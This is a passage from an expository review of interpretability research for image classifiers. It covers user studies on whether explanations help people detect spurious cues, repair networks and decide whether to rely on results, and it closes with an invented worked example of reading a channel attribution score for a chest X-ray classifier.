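| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that information about hidden units can help people. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scoring the channels, because the CRP group also had example images and the other groups didn't. A study could separate the two effects by giving another group the same kind of display for randomly chosen channels. Participants also knew which cue to look for, but still blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no influence.

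An engineer checking a new network may not know what cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some classifiers relied on a cue the researchers had planted, such as a tag in the image, and only some participants were warned that there might be one.

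The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifiers. One of the explanations, TCAV, uses a direction in a hidden layer to measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifiers, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected those classifiers. A rating of 3 isn't good evidence that someone noticed the fault, since people who saw the influential training images also gave sound classifiers a 3. None of the explanations scored individual units.

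Pixel maps can also raise false alarms. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the network didn't use it. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, but it evaluates them with a computed score rather than by what people notice.

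People may also see a cue and not recognise it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants a simulated AI's decisions about whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five example images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original image, this suggested that the AI was using the background. A video had warned participants that examples can be too similar.

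On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 60.1 when the examples kept the person's distance from the tracks and 48.5 when they didn't. The background was irrelevant, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between examples that kept it (55.0) and examples that didn't (53.6). Only 5 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background. The participants were rating how well the AI had done its job, and might have been more critical if the researchers had asked them to look for irrelevant cues.

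*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents an automatic search for features that a vision transformer relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. It found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". This avoids the expense of inspecting every unit by hand. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their test on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. But the automatic search could miss a misleading cue that often accompanies the class in the real world too.

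### Repairing a fault

People can sometimes repair a network without labels. Ghorbani and Zou improved their face classifier by deleting filters with negative Shapley values, without knowing what the filters detected. A label matters more when a harmful filter also does something useful.

Achtibat and colleagues studied an ImageNet-trained VGG16 that used a watermark to help recognise photographs of safes. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and found that these channels supported the prediction but weren't decisive. One of them also responded to watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops and can openers, and the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs. Deleting this channel would make the network rely less on watermarks but could make it worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting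 the channel's use only for the affected classes.

Most evidence on whether people can choose what to remove comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use those to predict the class. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which people's choices of what to prune worked better than random choices and only slightly worse than automatic selection or retraining. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark concepts that look irrelevant, as snow would be for recognising a wolf. Because the concepts in these models are named, users don't have to work out what a hidden unit detects, so good results may not carry over to an ordinary CNN.

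### Deciding whether to rely on a result

An explanation helps with this decision if it makes people more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. Asking people how well they understand the explanation is a poor way to measure this. In the study of the black border, people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing. CRP users did best but rated their explanations the least clear. It is therefore hard to draw conclusions from studies in which people only judge how interpretable something looks, such as the survey of 38 people in *FaCT* (2025).

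Furby et al. designed a more useful comparison. They gave some participants an accurate model and others an inaccurate one. Participants saw no explanation, saw the model's concepts, or could both see and correct the concepts. Furby et al. had found no earlier evidence that such corrections improve how well a person and a model perform together. The same design could test whether scores for hidden units help people reject wrong answers, but no one seems to have tried this.

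### "Channel 412 contributed 38%"

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia, heart failure or healthy. A doctor receives an X-ray with the network's diagnosis, "pneumonia", and a report that reads "channel 412 contributed 38% of the logit for pneumonia". The report and all the figures below are invented.

| What the doctor still doesn't know | Check |
|---|---|
| What baseline did the software use? | Ask for it, then recompute the score from a set of healthy scans. |
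| Does the channel favour pneumonia over the other diagnoses? | Score the difference between the two highest logits. |
| How much negative evidence cancelled out? | Add up the positive and negative contributions separately. |
| Would the diagnosis change without the channel? | Fix the channel at its mean and run the network again, then do the same for similar channels together. |
| What does the channel detect? | Look at scans across its whole range of activations, then test the label on new scans and by editing this one. |
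| Is that a sound medical reason? | Ask a radiologist, then add the cue to scans without it and see whether the diagnosis changes. |

Suppose the baseline is a black image with a pneumonia logit of 0. The logit on this scan is 5.0, and the channel contributed 1.9 of that, or 38%. Because a black image contains no chest, some of the 1.9 may come from ribs, which are also visible on healthy scans. If the baseline is instead a set of healthy scans with an average logit of 1.0, the difference to explain is 4.0, and the channel might contribute only 0.2 of that, or 5%.

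Heart failure can also make the lungs look cloudy, and its logit on this scan is 4.4. If channel 412 adds 2.1 to that logit, the channel reduces pneumonia's lead by 0.2 and so counts against a diagnosis of pneumonia. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar reversal in a VGG16, where a channel for keyboard keys counted in favour of "laptop" and against "remote control".

Channel 412's 38% is its share of the total after negative contributions are subtracted. If the positive contributions add up to 12 and the negative ones to −7, the total is still 5, but channel 412 supplied only 16% of the evidence for pneumonia, and several other channels could have larger shares.

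Fixing channel 412 at its mean might lower the model's score for pneumonia to 4.6 and its score for heart failure to 4.0, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Other channels may be responding to the same thing. If fixing all of them together puts heart failure ahead, the diagnosis depends on what they detect, even though it doesn't depend on channel 412 alone.

Suppose the scans that most activate a channel all have the word "portable" printed in a corner. The label "portable marker" would fit those scans, but the channel may respond to something else on the scan being explained. To find out, one can cover the marker on that scan and see whether the activation falls. It also helps to look at other scans that activate the channel about as strongly as that one does.

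Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the marker may help to predict pneumonia without showing anything about the lungs. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. They stress that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes expertise in the field, so this part of the check needs a radiologist.

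They also give a way to measure how much a network relies on a cue. The cue is added to images that lack it and that the network doesn't assign to the class in question, and one counts how many the network then assigns to that class. In their experiments, they treated a change in more than 85% of the images as reliance on the cue and a change in fewer than 10% as no reliance. If adding the word "portable" changes the diagnosis to pneumonia on 88 of 100 healthy scans, the doctor has good reason not to rely on the network's diagnosis, regardless of channel 412's share.
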